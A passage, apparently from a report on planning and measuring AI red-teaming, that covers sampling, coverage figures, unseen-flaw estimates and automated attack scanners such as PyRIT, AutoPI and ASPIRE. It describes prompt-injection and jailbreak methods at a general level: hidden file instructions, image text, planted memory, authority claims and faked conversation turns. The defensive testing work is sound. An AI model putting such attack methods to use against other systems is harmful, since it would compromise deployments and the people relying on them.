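Drawing tools separately solves the problem of which tools enter the sample, however the flaws cluster, but the test itself may still be inadequate. If the light test can't detect the shared flaw in one tool, it probably can't detect it in the others. If there is a 50% chance that the test can't reveal this kind of flaw in any tool, the chance of a finding can't exceed 50%, even if the team tests all 140. The 97 in the table is based on the assumption that each test misses flaws independently. Varying the testers and attacks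 across tools brings the real situation closer to that assumption.

### How auditors combine risk and chance

Auditors have long had more invoices and accounts than they could check. ISA 530, the international auditing standard on sampling, requires that every item in a group have a chance of selection if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the whole group. An auditor can also examine the ten largest payments, but the results apply only to those ten.

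The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies, selects audits for review both by risk and at random. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 of the firm's audits. Inspectors picked 48 because of their risk and 12 at random, and a team that looks into emerging topics chose the other four. According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspected firm cannot limit or influence the choice.

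The board says it picks audits at random to be unpredictable. It warns that the 64 audits are not a representative sample, so readers can't take the share with serious deficiencies as an estimate for all of Deloitte's work. In 2015 the board's chairman, James Doty, wondered whether more random selection would allow "better inferences about how pervasive audit deficiencies may be" (Whitehouse, 2015).

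The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance that luck explains the last drop at one in 14,000. It leaves open whether the firms did better audits, the inspectors changed their methods or the regulator became more lenient. A larger random sample each year would have helped to show whether inspectors had picked easier audits. It wouldn't have shown whether they had become less strict, and a red team that compares results across years has to watch for the same change in its own testers.

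A team can also combine risk and chance within a single sample. In stratified sampling, it divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws some products at random from each. To estimate the total number of flawed products as precisely as possible, it can use a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. If tests cost the same everywhere, the number of tests in each group should be proportional to:

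N × √(p × (1 − p))

N is the number of products in the group, and p is the team's guess at the share with a flaw. The square root measures how much the products are likely to differ. A group in which nearly all products have no flaw needs few tests, because the team already has a good idea of what it will find.

Suppose 40 of the 140 internal tools can read confidential data, and the team guesses that 30% of those 40 have a serious flaw, compared with 5% of the other 100. Dividing 48 tests by the rule gives 22 to the first group and 26 to the second. This example is invented and assumes that testing a tool finds every flaw in it.

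| Group | Tools | Tests | Flawed tools in the sample | Estimated flawed tools in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read confidential data | 40 | 22 | 7 | 13 |
| Cannot | 100 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 140 | 48 | 8 | 17 |

The team has to scale up each group's results separately. If it applied the flawed share of its whole sample, eight of 48, to all 140 tools, it would estimate 23 flawed tools instead of 17, because it tested a larger share of the risky tools than of the others. A bad guess at p makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the team still picks tools at random within each group.

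The same approach suits the whole portfolio. The company tests all 12 high-tier products every year, so it needs random sampling only for the other tiers. There, it can give the products it worries about most a higher chance of being picked.

### Keeping owners guessing

If medium-tier products are on a fixed three-year rotation, owners know after each test that the team won't return for three years. An owner who knows the date of the next test can tighten the filters that week and loosen them afterwards.

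Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. In its simplest form, an owner decides whether to take care or cut corners, and an inspector decides whether to test. Suppose that taking care costs the product team c days of work. Being caught costs it F days, in repairs and a delayed launch. The inspector tests with probability q, and a test detects a lapse with probability d. An owner who thinks only about the workload will take care if:

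q × d × F > c

If c is 5 days, F is 40 and d is 0.5, the owner takes care when the chance of a test is above 25%. The company spot-checks 20 of its 128 low-tier tools, so each has only about a 16% chance of being tested. An owner who cuts corners therefore saves five days and can expect to lose only about three. Raising the chance above 25% would take 33 checks. The extra checks would take about 26 more person-days, which could come from the 80 days the team has set aside for surprises.

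If every owner takes care, the tests find nothing, and the team may be tempted to spend its days elsewhere. Owners then start cutting corners, and testing becomes worthwhile again. In the game's standard solution, neither side settles on a fixed choice. Suppose a spot check takes two days and catching a lapse is worth 20 days to the company. The team will test only if more than 2/(0.5 × 20), or 20%, of owners are cutting corners, so about that share will keep doing it.

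The company can do better by committing in advance to a rate of spot checks. It could announce that every low-tier tool has a 30% chance of being checked each year, and keep to that even after a year without findings. Publishing the odds is useful because owners can't respond to a risk they don't know about, but naming the selected tools in advance would tell the other owners that they won't be checked.

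However, the threat of a test can't prevent mistakes that people don't recognise, and many flaws arise because nobody on the product team knew about a new kind of attack. Heavy penalties may also encourage owners to hide problems from the red team, which depends on their help.

### Evidence from roads and workplaces

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of inspection in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, each project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that an audit was certain and the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

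To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and checked local prices and wages. They compared the estimated cost with what each village had reported spending. On average, 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in villages with them. Because news travels between neighbouring villages, Olken assigned the audits to whole subdistricts and allowed for that clustering in the analysis. The result is fairly uncertain, and one version of the analysis put the reduction at 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5.

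Most of the audits' effect seems to have come from the threat of being audited. Some villages were audited during construction and again afterwards, while others were audited only afterwards, once the engineers had taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. The effect was largest where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

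Officials also adapted by giving more project jobs to relatives, which the auditors didn't check for. If a red team always tests for prompt injection, product teams might likewise work on preventing it and neglect everything else.

Every audited village knew the auditors were coming, so the experiment shows that expected audits work but provides little evidence about surprise ones. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost, but did not test this. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on unpredictability in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. They randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to run drunk-driving checkpoints either always at the best location or in random rotation among three locations. Other stations carried on as usual.

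Rotating the checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, even though the police had chosen the most promising spots for them. They also caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks went by, apparently because drivers had learned to avoid them. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, if drivers had started with accurate beliefs about the campaign, the best plan would have been a short one with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road, so they do not conclude that the police should always spread out. The case for randomness is strongest when people learn quickly and can go elsewhere. Product managers in one company talk to each other, so they probably learn faster than drivers.

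An inspection can also improve the place inspected, whether or not anyone feared it beforehand. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it didn't inspect. After the inspections, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Jobs, sales and the firms' survival showed no sign of damage.

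The random choice was crucial because about half of US workplace inspections follow a complaint or an accident, as Levine (2012) told Congress in testimony about the study. Injuries tend to drop after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspector who arrives after an accident will seem to have helped even if the visit achieved nothing. A red team that tests products after incidents can overestimate its effect in the same way. The researchers also counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspections often lead firms to keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise.

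The study wasn't a true randomised trial. In a review, the US Department of Labor rated its evidence as moderate because the researchers lacked the list from which the agency had drawn its names and had to find matching workplaces themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces to visit. The study measured the effect of a visit on the workplace that received it, while Olken measured mainly the effect of expecting one. A red team can hope for both effects, but neither study shows how large they would be for AI products.

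### Are random tests a waste of experts?

A manager might reasonably object to sending scarce experts to test a tool that tidies meeting notes. With the values from the earlier examples, each day of random checks on the low tier prevents $1,080 of expected loss, so 40 days prevent about $43,000. Each day spent on products like the customer assistant prevents $5,000, so the same 40 days there would prevent $200,000. Random checks of the low tier therefore cost the company about $157,000 a year in expected losses that the team could have prevented elsewhere.

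The California study doesn't fully answer this objection. The agency picked workplaces at random from dangerous industries, so the results support random checks of risky products more strongly than random checks of harmless ones.

The best reply is that the $1,080 is itself a guess, which depends on the company having put the tool in the right tier. Testing only high-tier products and products that someone already suspects can't reveal an unsuspected danger in the low tier. An incident can, but only after it has done harm. To find out sooner whether its tiers are wrong, the company has to look at some products it has labeled as safe.

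In 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in nine of the 42 Deloitte audits it had picked for their risk, and in three of the 14 it had picked in other ways. The rate was 21% in both groups, so the audits that inspectors considered risky were no more likely to be deficient that year than the others they inspected. Fourteen audits is a small sample, four of them weren't picked at random, and inspectors may have been choosing audits in which a mistake would do more damage. But without those 14, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether the risk ranking worked.

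In 2025 all three deficient audits were among the 48 risk-based picks, and none was among the other 16. This is only weak evidence that the ranking works. If the 16 had been just as likely to be deficient as the 48, there would still have been a 36% chance that none of them was.

Some random checks need less than two days of expert time. The company could compare each owner's answers with the tool's actual permissions for all 128 low-tier tools, which would catch changes like those to the notes tool. The team needs the longer tests to find dangers that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

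If two of this year's 20 spot checks each find a tool that belongs in the high tier, the best estimate is that about 13 of the 128 tools are in the wrong tier. Moving the two that the company found isn't enough, because about 11 others are probably still misplaced.

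## Coverage: the tested share of what?

If the company keeps to its plan, it will test 52 of its 200 deployments this year: all 12 in the high tier, 20 in the medium tier and 20 low-tier tools drawn at random. The red team could accurately report that it covered 26% of the portfolio, or about 76% if it weighted each deployment by the damage a flaw could do. Coverage is the tested share of a stated list, so readers can't interpret a figure like "80% coverage" without knowing what is on the list and what counts as a test.

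### One set of tests, seven figures

Five of the company's products show how far such figures can differ. The table gives the average loss from a serious flaw in each product and the results of five types of attack. "Failed" means the team tried the attack without success, and a dash means nobody tried it.

| Deployment | Possible loss | Typed request | Instruction hidden in a file | Text on an image | Less common language | Planted memory |
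|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | $5,000,000 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Customer assistant | $500,000 | Failed | Worked | Failed | Failed | – |
| Internal summariser | $20,000 | Failed | Worked | – | – | – |
| Job-advert tool | $20,000 | Failed | Failed | – | – | – |
| Warranty chatbot | $10,000 | Failed | Failed | – | – | – |

The team could describe this work with any of the following figures.

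| What the team counts | On the list | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Possible loss | $5,550,000 | $550,000 | 10% |
| Attack types tried on at least one product | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Attack types, counted separately for each product | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Pairs of settings on the customer assistant | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Groups of three settings | 32 | 20 | 63% |
| Full combinations of settings | 16 | 5 | 31% |

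Unlike a count of products, weighting by possible loss reveals that the team skipped the payment agent. But the weights are the company's own guesses. If the company still estimated the notes tool's possible loss at $20,000 after the tool gained access to an inbox, leaving the tool untested would barely change the percentage.

The two rows about attack types differ because the team tried some attacks on only one product. Someone who reads that the team tried an attack using text on an image may wrongly assume that it tried it on every product that accepts images.

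The last three rows need more explanation. The customer assistant has four features that its owner can switch on or off: file uploads, web search, memory and access to customer accounts. That makes 16 combinations, and the team attacked the assistant in five of them. One had every feature off, and the other four each had exactly one feature off. For any two features, these five tests include both on, both off, and each on without the other, so they cover every pair of settings. The other 11 combinations remain untested.

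This approach is called combinatorial testing, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has promoted it for ordinary software. NIST researchers examined failures in several kinds of software and found that most depended on one setting or on two together, and none depended on more than six. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten on-off features have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings.

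For an AI product, testing every pair of features once is only a start. None of the five tests turned on all four features together, though most customers may use the assistant that way, so the tests would miss an attack that needs all four. One failed attempt is also weak evidence, because an attack may work only one time in 100. The team should attack the most common combination repeatedly, then use pair coverage to choose which other combinations to test.

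### Attacks that someone tried and attacks that worked

Researchers who build automated attackers often count a type of attack as covered only if it succeeded. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) does this with PIAtlas, a catalogue that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the hidden instruction. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching languages, and these divide into 132 sub-techniques. The paper's tool, AutoPI, has a language model write an attack for each sub-technique and rework any that fail.

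They ran it against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, in nearly 950 simulated tasks involving banking, travel and office work. At least one attack succeeded in each of the six classes, in 31 of the 34 techniques and in 78 of the 132 sub-techniques. Coverage was therefore 100%, 91% or 59%, depending on how finely the list divides attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "full category coverage" for a different tool. But its list has only six categories, and a single successful prompt counts as covering a category.

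AutoPI also tried the other 54 sub-techniques, but none succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the model resists them, because AutoPI works through the catalogue in order and leaves a scenario after the first success, so later sub-techniques get fewer chances.

AutoPI broke only six of 97 scenarios against a stronger model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and ten sub-techniques succeeded under a stricter labelling rule. Coverage measured by successes fell from 59% to 8%, although the tool had the same catalogue. A red team that reported only the attacks that worked would seem to have been least thorough with its safest products. A report therefore needs both the share of sub-techniques tried, which describes the team's effort, and the share that worked, which describes the product's weakness.

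Counting successful types is more useful for comparing attackers on the same target. One rival, Climbing the Hill, was trained to attack through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It broke 84% of the scenarios, about twice AutoPI's 43%, but used only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI also broke more scenarios with fewer techniques when it kept refining one strong opening attack. With 529 attempts per scenario, it broke 67% using 20 techniques this way, compared with 43% using 31 techniques when it worked through the catalogue.

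Breadth matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, faking a turn in the conversation, the model withstood the attacks in only 36%, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not exhausted even that technique.

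AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it builds its attacks from the same catalogue used to score them. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the catalogue, that rival did as well or better across all scenarios.

### More success, less variety

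*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for distinct vulnerabilities, each a combination of a consequence (such as an unauthorised payment), an attack method, and a source (the place where the attacker hides the instruction). One part of the system explores new combinations, and another builds on promising ones. The exploring part alone found 81 distinct vulnerabilities, and 40.0% of its tests succeeded. The other part alone found 24, although 45.5% of its tests succeeded. Together they found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%.

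He and colleagues also measure how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread over different types. If there are K types and p is the share of findings in each type, the normalised entropy is:

−(sum of p × ln p over all types) / ln K

Normalized entropy is 1 if every type of consequence has the same share of the findings and 0 if all the findings belong to one type. Suppose ten findings fall into four types, with seven in one type and one in each of the others. Their entropy is 0.94 and the maximum for four types is 1.39, so the normalized entropy is 0.94/1.39, or 0.68. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two findings picked at random belong to different types, which is 53% here.

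The measures apply to consequences, methods and sources, but He and colleagues publish values only for methods and consequences. They tried four language models as the attacker. Entropy across methods was nearly the same, at 0.77 to 0.79, but entropy across consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. The model with the lowest consequence score, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, varied its methods about as much as the others did but mostly caused the same few kinds of harm. These measures also depend on the list of types, because findings spread evenly over four types score 1 even if the list omits a fifth.

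The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. In one set of simulated tasks, a defence called PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points, and another, MELON, lowered it by just over one. But according to Damianakis and Psounis, MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while PI-Guard removed 12.5%.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how the variety of an automated attacker's attacks changed as it learned. Tava trained one language model to attack another, rewarding the attacker only for success, and trained the defender to refuse attacks that had worked. He measured variety by using software to turn each attack into a point, with similar texts close together, and averaging the distances between attacks that pursued the same harmful request.

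In all three runs, the attacker lost 37% to 39% of its variety, while the share of requests for which its first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical scenarios and stories accounted for none of the 20 successes before training, but for 63% of those near the end of training.

The narrowing is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Tava decided to stop training after seeing measurements below his threshold, which can exaggerate a result. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to lie closer together. When he compared attacks of similar length, the narrowing was 28% to 32%. The experiment used two fairly small models and 26 harmful requests. It had no comparison group, so it can't show what caused the narrowing.

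A human team that earns praise for each finding has a similar incentive to repeat whatever works. If its findings double in a year but nearly all rely on one trick, the team has mostly learned how many products are vulnerable to it.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The measures so far cover only types of attack or flaw that somebody has listed. The findings also contain a clue about the types that nobody has seen. If the same few flaws keep turning up, the team has probably found most of what its methods can reveal. If many types have turned up only once, others are probably still missing. The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number:

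chance that the next finding is a new type = types seen exactly once / findings so far

Suppose the team has 40 findings of 12 types. Three types account for 28 of the findings, three others appear twice each, and six appear once each. The estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of types:

types seen + (n − 1)/n × (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

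Here n is the number of findings. The formula gives 12 + 39/40 × 36/6, or about 18 types, so the team has found roughly two thirds of them.

Ecologists use such methods to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of the animals. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find failures. He treated each distinct path through the program's code as a species. He ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was less than one in a million.

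The estimates of the total were less steady. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and was finding very few new ones, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

A red team has dozens of findings instead of millions of inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error limit for the Good–Turing estimate. With 95% confidence, the error after n independent observations is at most:

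1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

The worst-case error is about five percentage points for 10,000 findings but 83 points for 40, which is too large to be useful. The actual error is usually smaller, but the team should read its 15% only as a sign that new types are still turning up. The estimate also depends on how testers label their findings. If they had filed two of the six single findings under a common type, the estimate would have been 10%.

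The standard formula assumes that each observation has one label, but one test may reveal several flaws. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure. This limit allows for several flaws per test and remains valid however often the tester checks it.

### When testers adapt and attackers search elsewhere

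The Good–Turing estimate treats findings as random draws from a pool that doesn't change. But a modern fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, and human experts also pursue whatever has just worked. Ten minutes into a run on the image library, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. The fuzzer reached 83.3% because its adaptive search had suddenly found a way into new code.

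Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the chance of finding a particular error can rise during such a run, and they propose estimators that allow for this. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026) that adaptive search still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach.

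A more serious difficulty is that real attackers may use methods the team never tries. Böhme notes that his estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Microsoft's team, for example, got a model to comply by writing requests on images. A team that sent only text could have brought its Good–Turing estimate close to zero without discovering this. A low estimate means the team will probably find little by continuing in the same way, but it is not evidence about what somebody else could find.

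The company can check this by hiring an outside tester for a week and withholding the team's notes. If four of the outsider's ten findings are of new types, the team's 15% figure was probably too low for an attacker with that person's methods.

### Evidence from code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that its tests run. Software developers have long argued about how far to trust this figure. A test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs, but it can run faulty code without revealing the fault.

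For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes created 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They planted small faults in the programs and counted how many each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.95 (1 would mean that the two rankings match perfectly). But those sets also contained more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate, and for one program it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Stricter definitions of coverage were hardly better at predicting how many faults a set would catch. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage can identify neglected parts of a program but should not be a target.

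At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented a study of 250 Java projects with nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that coverage was strongly related to fault-finding, and that including the number of tests did not improve the predictions.

Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that comparing random sets of equal size is misleading. Developers write tests to check particular behaviour, not to reach a chosen number of random tests. The comparison can also hide a real relationship when nearly every set catches the fault. In one example, a random tenth of the available tests had a 91% chance of catching a fault, so even a perfect relationship would have given a correlation of only about 0.56.

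Chen and colleagues then tried a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. Tests chosen because they reached new code caught more faults than the same number chosen at random. But when the researchers removed tests while keeping coverage complete, the smaller sets lost much of their ability to catch faults.

None of these studies involved AI products, but a red team can still learn from both findings. Looking for gaps in coverage is a good way to choose the next test, but reaching a given percentage is a poor reason to stop, because a much weaker set of tests can reach it too. A percentage of attack types is even harder to interpret than a percentage of lines of code, because attack types are much less clearly defined.

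### A target of 100%

Suppose the company's board orders the red team to test 100% of deployments by the end of the year, without specifying how long a test must take. Light tests of the 148 deployments outside the current plan would need 296 person-days. The team has 80 to spare, so it needs another 216. It could free them by cutting the time for six of the 12 high-tier products from 40 days each to two.

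| | Current plan | Plan to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Deep engagements | 12 | 6 |
| Standard engagements | 20 | 20 |
| Light engagements | 20 | 174 |
| Person-days | 720 | 788 |
| Share of deployments tested | 26% | 100% |
| High-tier products tested at the required depth | 100% | 50% |
| Share of possible loss tested at the required depth | 76% | 46% |

The last row assumes a possible loss of $5 million for each high-tier product, $500,000 for each medium-tier product and $20,000 for each low-tier one. A product counts only if its test was as deep as its tier requires.

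In the earlier example, a deep test of the payment agent prevented $720,000 of expected loss. If a two-day light test finds 10% of serious flaws instead of 60%, it prevents only $120,000, so replacing deep tests with light ones for six similar products would add $3.6 million of expected loss. The extra tests in the low tier would prevent about $230,000, and those in the medium tier would prevent about $800,000 if a light test there finds 20% of serious flaws. Overall, meeting the target would increase expected loss by about $2.6 million. It would make sense only if a serious flaw in each of the six products cost less than about $1.4 million.

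A team under pressure can also reach 100% by changing the definitions. It could count 28 assistants as tested after one deep engagement on the model and harness they share, or count an automated scan as a test. Or it could stop looking for forgotten deployments. If the company has 230 products, testing the 200 in its inventory covers only 87% of them.

The board has a point, because a deployment nobody looks at can stay in the wrong tier for years. The company can reasonably demand a quick check of every product's permissions. For expert tests, a better target is to test every high-tier product to the depth its tier requires.

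### What to put in the report

The red team could fit an honest account of its year into one short table. The figures for attacks and findings are invented.

| Figure | This year |
|---|---|
| Deployments on the inventory | 200, as of 1 December |
| Tested at the depth the tier requires | High: 12 of 12. Medium: 20 of 60. Low: 20 of 128 |
| Share of estimated possible loss in those 52 products | 76% |
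| Attack types tried | 16 of 20 on at least one product, 9 of 20 on every high-tier product |
| Attack types that worked at least once | 7 |
| Attack types that nobody tried | Audio, video, planted memory, third-party skills |
| Findings | 40, of 12 types, including six types seen only once |
| Serious findings in the 20 random checks | 1 |

The random checks need their own row because only they are a fair sample of the low tier. The team should also resist requests to combine the rows into one score. Averaging the coverage of the three tiers, for example, gives 50%, which is far from the figure for any of them.

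## Automated scans as a first pass

The company's plan leaves 148 of its 200 deployments without an expert test this year. An automated scan, which is a set of attacks that software runs with little expert time, could test all of them in a few weeks. The red team uses the results to decide where its experts should look.

### How a scan works

To scan the customer assistant, the team and its software would go through five steps:

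1. A person writes down goals, such as "make the assistant reveal another customer's address".
2. The software turns each goal into many attacks. It might put the request inside a well-known trick, translate it, encode it or have a language model write something new.
3. It sends each attack to the assistant, often several times. In longer conversations, an attacking model reads each reply and writes the next message.
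4. Another model, called a judge, reads the answers and marks those that achieved the goal.
5. A person checks the marked answers. Until someone has reproduced the flaw, a marked answer is an alert, not a finding.

Microsoft's PyRIT is an early and widely used tool of this kind. It began in 2022 as a collection of one-off scripts and was released publicly in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe six parts that users can combine. Datasets hold the prompts, converters rewrite them or turn them into images or sound, and targets connect the tool to the system under attack. Scorers grade the answers, a memory records everything, and orchestrators run the whole attack.

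Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which players trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The attacking model got through the first four of ten levels. But the scoring could be lenient. In one conversation, the judge counted the password POTENTIAL as revealed even though the chatbot had left out the second T when listing its letters.

When Microsoft announced PyRIT in 2024, it already promised to turn weeks of work into hours, as its team had done for one Copilot product by generating several thousand malicious prompts and grading the answers. But sending and grading prompts is only part of the job. Before Microsoft released its Phi-3 models, the team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing versions of the models for 15 kinds of harm, and it held some of the longer conversations by hand. PyRIT is now part of Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, a service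 that Microsoft (2025) extended to test AI agents as well as models.

### Three hours with an agent in charge

A PyRIT user has to know which attacks suit a system and write code to combine them. Newer tools give that work to an AI agent. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one made by Dreadnode, where all three work. The user types a goal in plain English. The agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt, writes a program to run them, and sorts the results by severity.

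In their case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout with 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three kinds of attack and tried prompts both unchanged and rewritten in four ways. The agent took about three hours and 7,727 tries to complete 674 attacks, and nobody wrote any code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, because 573 of the 674 attacks produced what they call a finding. But they class only 401 attacks as full successes and 20 as partial ones. The other 253 ended in refusals, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must have been refusals. Counting only full and partial successes, the rate would be about 62%.

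The three-hour test is impressive, but it doesn't show that the agent can replace weeks of expert work. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, and say that a comprehensive test would take days. The target was a model by itself, with no customer records to leak or payments to make. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so a blind spot could have affected both.

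They do cite a 2025 study, co-written by two of them, of 214,271 attempts at 30 hacking challenges for AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This is good evidence that automation helps when the goal is already defined and a computer can check whether the attacker reached it. A red team facing an unfamiliar product often has neither a defined goal nor an automatic way to check for success.

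### A scan as a screening test

The red team can use an automated scan to decide which deployments to examine closely, much as doctors use a cheap screening test to decide who needs a more expensive examination. Many of the people the test flags are healthy, and it misses some who have the disease. A scan can likewise flag deployments that have no problem and miss some that do.

Suppose 20 of the company's 200 deployments have a serious flaw. The scan flags 70% of the flawed deployments and 20% of the sound ones.

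| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No serious flaw | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A deployment picked at random has a 10% chance of being flawed. Among the 50 deployments flagged by the scan, 14 are flawed, or 28%. If light tests find half of the flaws, a team that tests all 50 flagged deployments can expect to find seven flaws, compared with two or three in 50 random deployments. Either plan takes 100 person-days.

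Most of the flags are still wrong, because the company has nine sound deployments for every flawed one. If b is the share of deployments with a serious flaw, c is the share of those that the scan catches, and a is its false-alarm rate, then:

share of flagged deployments that are flawed = c × b / (c × b + a × (1 − b))

The same scan therefore means different things in different groups.

| Share of the group with a serious flaw | Flawed share of flagged deployments | Flawed share of unflagged deployments |
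|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 1% |
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 40% | 70% | 20% |

A product that experts already suspect can still be worth testing after a clean scan. The payment agent in the earlier example had a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a clean scan would reduce that to about 14%. An expert's day on it would then be worth roughly $8,300, down from $18,000. If the scan flagged the internal summariser, its chance of a flaw would rise from 40% to 70%, but a day on it would still be worth only $1,890. The team should therefore use scan results to update p in the formula for the value of a test, rather than choose which products to test from the scan results alone.

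The 70% and 20% are invented, and real scans can be much noisier. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and could read files, send emails and run commands. Between 70% and 90% of the alerts were false, meaning that no hidden instruction had caused the agent's suspicious-looking behavior. When the researchers rewarded the search partly for triggering alerts, one run produced 18 alerts and no real attacks.

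The results also depended on luck. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the search from five random starting points each, and the number of alerts ranged from 0 to 16. Neither version was consistently better. The averages settled after three or four runs, so a team that scans each product only once could easily flag the wrong ones.

To test its own scan, the company could run it on the 52 deployments that experts are testing this year and hide the results from the experts until they finish. This would give only a rough estimate of the scan's catch rate. If the experts found serious flaws in ten deployments and the scan had flagged seven of those, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The estimate would also leave out any flaws that both the experts and the scan missed.

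### Ranking deployments by their scores

A scan produces an attack success rate for each deployment, so a manager may want to sort the list and start at the top. Suppose these are two of the results:

| | Refund assistant | Job-advert tool |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Issue a refund that the customer isn't due | Write an advert that discourages women from applying |
| Tries per goal | 1 | 20 |
| Share of goals achieved | 10% | 60% |

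The job-advert tool may appear six times as vulnerable as the refund assistant only because it was given 20 tries per goal. If each try had a 4.5% chance of working, 20 tries would achieve about 60% of the goals, since 1 − 0.955^20 is about 0.6. On a single try, the job-advert tool would be less vulnerable than the refund assistant. Giving both products the same number of tries would fix that problem, but the scores would still measure different harms. They don't show whether a 10% chance of losing money is worse than a 4.5% chance of a discriminatory advert.

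In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that attack success rates often can't show which of two systems is safer, or which of two attacks is stronger. They say a meaningful comparison requires that the rates estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it accurately. A medical trial would fail the first requirement if it compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

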